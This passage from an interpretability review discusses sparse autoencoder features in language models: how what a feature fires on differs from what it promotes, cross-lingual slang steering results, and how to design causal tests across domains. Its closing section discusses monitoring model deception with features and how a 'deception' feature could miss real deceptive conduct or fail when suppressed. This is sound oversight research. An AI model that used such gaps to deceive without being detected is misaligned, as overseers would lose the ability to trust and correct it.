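A shift between what a feature fires on and what it promotes isn't a defect, because a language model predicts the next word. A text about tourism is likely to name a destination, so it makes sense for a tourism feature to promote destinations. But a label based on firing would not reveal some of these effects. For example, one feature that Neuronpedia labels "isolation and individualism" fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

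The activations and logit changes are measured, but the percentages depend heavily on a language model's judgement. DeepSeek wrote the descriptions and test prompts, judged the output descriptions and rated the connections. A language model also helped classify the relations, and the researchers reviewed the classifications. The boundary between "equivalent" and "shift" is especially uncertain. A feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a shift, although its input and output seem about as closely related as construction materials and mortar.

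Two of the researchers independently classified 40 features and agreed on 70% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues call this substantial, but it is moderate on the usual scale. They don't report how often the classifier agreed with either person. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 87% of DeepSeek's pass decisions on output descriptions and 80% of those on connections, but it didn't repeat the three-way classification.

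The 7% for breaks may also be too low, because the agent keeps revising until DeepSeek accepts a connection. Of the 215 features, 200 eventually passed the third test as well, and the 15 that didn't equal the number of breaks. The classifier's prompt included the rating from the third test, so its output may have largely reproduced that rating. The finding that many features promote something other than what they detect is therefore more reliable than any of the three percentages.

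### Features that matter but have no fixed effect

Some features fire consistently and influence the output, but in a different direction each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* looked for features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to pairs of words, such as "find" for the pair "smell" and "produce". The model then had to give the right label when a pair appeared among unrelated words.

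The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of these prompts, regardless of wording. Nine features qualified in a TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Ablating all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had originally answered correctly. Ablating nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials, so the original nine clearly contributed to the task.

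Yet the effects of ablating a single feature of this kind were usually scattered over many directions in the logits. That makes sense if the feature helps to copy or look up a word, because the word is different each time. Even features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, rarely had a single consistent effect. A cross-domain test shouldn't require the same tokens to rise everywhere, because some features consistently help the model succeed at a task even when the tokens they affect differ.

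### Slang features in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) come closest to a cross-domain causal test in *A Universal Vibe?*, a study of informal language. They collected 8,621 uses of words with both a literal and a slang sense in English, Hebrew or Russian, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they ranked features by the difference in firing rate between slang and literal uses.

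Ten features at layer 20 were in the top 100 for all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7.

Even these shared features were not highly sensitive in every language. One fired on 41% of the slang tokens in English and 43% in Russian, but only 13% in Hebrew. It fired on at most 1% of literal tokens in each language. Each word appears in both its slang and literal senses, but this may not fully control for the word itself. If "bomb" is used as slang more often than other words, a feature for bombs will look like a slang feature. "Bomb" is among the five most common slang terms in both the Hebrew and Russian data.

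For the causal test, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten decoder directions into a vector **v** of length 1 and added *α***v** to the model's activations as it completed 20 sentence openings in each language. They used six values of *α* from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. The table gives the correlation between *α* and formality and, where the researchers checked it, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and a person's.

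| Language | Used to choose features | Steering and formality | GPT-4o-mini and human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| German | no | −0.46 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | no | −0.51 | not checked |
| Hindi | no | −0.43 | not checked |
| Thai | no | −0.50 | not checked |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 | not checked |
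| Amharic | no | −0.44 | not checked |

The effect held in all six languages not used to choose the features. Average formality in these languages fell from 0.55 at the lowest *α* to 0.25 at the highest. A correlation between −0.33 and −0.51 means steering strength accounts for 11% to 26% of the variation in formality, a moderate effect.

Random features had almost no effect. Kialy and colleagues made five vectors from ten random features each and tested them at *α* = −150, 0 and 150. The average correlation was 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the slang features at the same settings. All the vectors had the same length, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference. But this control covered only one of the six new languages, and *α* = 150 is outside the range where the researchers considered the text reliably coherent.

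About 10% of completions in the main experiment switched language, usually to English, and switching was more common when *α* was positive. A Georgian sentence that ends in English slang may count as informal without showing that the features control informality in Georgian. Scoring only the completions that stayed in the target language would separate changes in informality from changes in language.

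Another test suggests that firing poorly predicts which features will steer best. For each of the three original languages, the researchers took features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two but not for that language. Steering with these features produced correlations of −0.72 to −0.77 at layer 20, so strong steering in a language didn't require the features that best distinguished slang in that language.

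### Designing a causal test across domains

Suppose a researcher uses the uncertainty feature from the earlier example to steer a model in three domains. Readers who don't know which continuations came from the steered model judge how many express uncertainty.

| Domain | No steering | Matched random features | Uncertainty feature | Effect beyond random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 20% | 22% | 60% | 38 points |
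| Code comments | 10% | 12% | 45% | 33 points |
| Medical notes | 30% | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

In medical notes, steering the feature raises uncertainty by 22 points, but almost any disturbance of that size does too, perhaps because it makes the text vaguer. Without random features for comparison, steering would seem to work there. Researchers therefore have to run this control in every domain, and the random features should match the chosen one in firing rate, usual strength and the size of the change.

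The intervention also has to be the same in every domain. For steering, that means adding the same amount of the feature at comparable positions in the text. Ablation is harder to compare because it removes more where the feature is more active. If the feature doesn't fire on medical notes, ablating it there changes nothing, which only repeats the result of the firing test. If the feature does fire but ablating it has no effect, the model may still use it, since other features may carry the same information. Ablating the feature together with its likely substitutes would help to check this.

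Finally, the researcher has to choose which outcome to measure before looking at the results. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, some will always become more likely, and it is easy to find a theme among them afterwards. The choice of measure can also change which domain looks successful. When Joshi and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards different subjects, the outputs' similarity to the passages used to choose the features rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for law and from 0.14 to 0.38 for medicine. But a separate classifier labelled only 42% of the legal outputs as legal, while it labelled 97% of the medical outputs as medical. One legal output included "appeal grounds Court proceedings Court of Appeal", which uses legal vocabulary but isn't a sentence.

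### Monitoring with a feature that has no effect

A feature can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't influence the model's output. *Position* defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track a concept, without requiring them to affect the output. If a feature fires reliably on toxic messages in every relevant domain, a company can use it to flag them whether or not the model uses that information. This use also fits Girrbach and Akata's view of features as thematic components rather than separate controls.

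Monitoring the model's own conduct is harder. A "deception" feature with no effect on the output may fire on text about deception, and so might miss cases where the model deceives someone without mentioning deception. High sensitivity on known deceptive outputs is still good evidence that the monitor works on similar outputs. Causal evidence would help with unfamiliar ones. If ablating the feature stopped the model from deceiving people in every domain tested, we would have more reason to expect the feature to fire when the model deceives someone in a new domain.

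The distinction matters most when someone wants to use the same feature to detect and prevent a behaviour. If the feature detects deception but doesn't help cause it, suppressing the feature would disable the detector and leave the deception unchanged.
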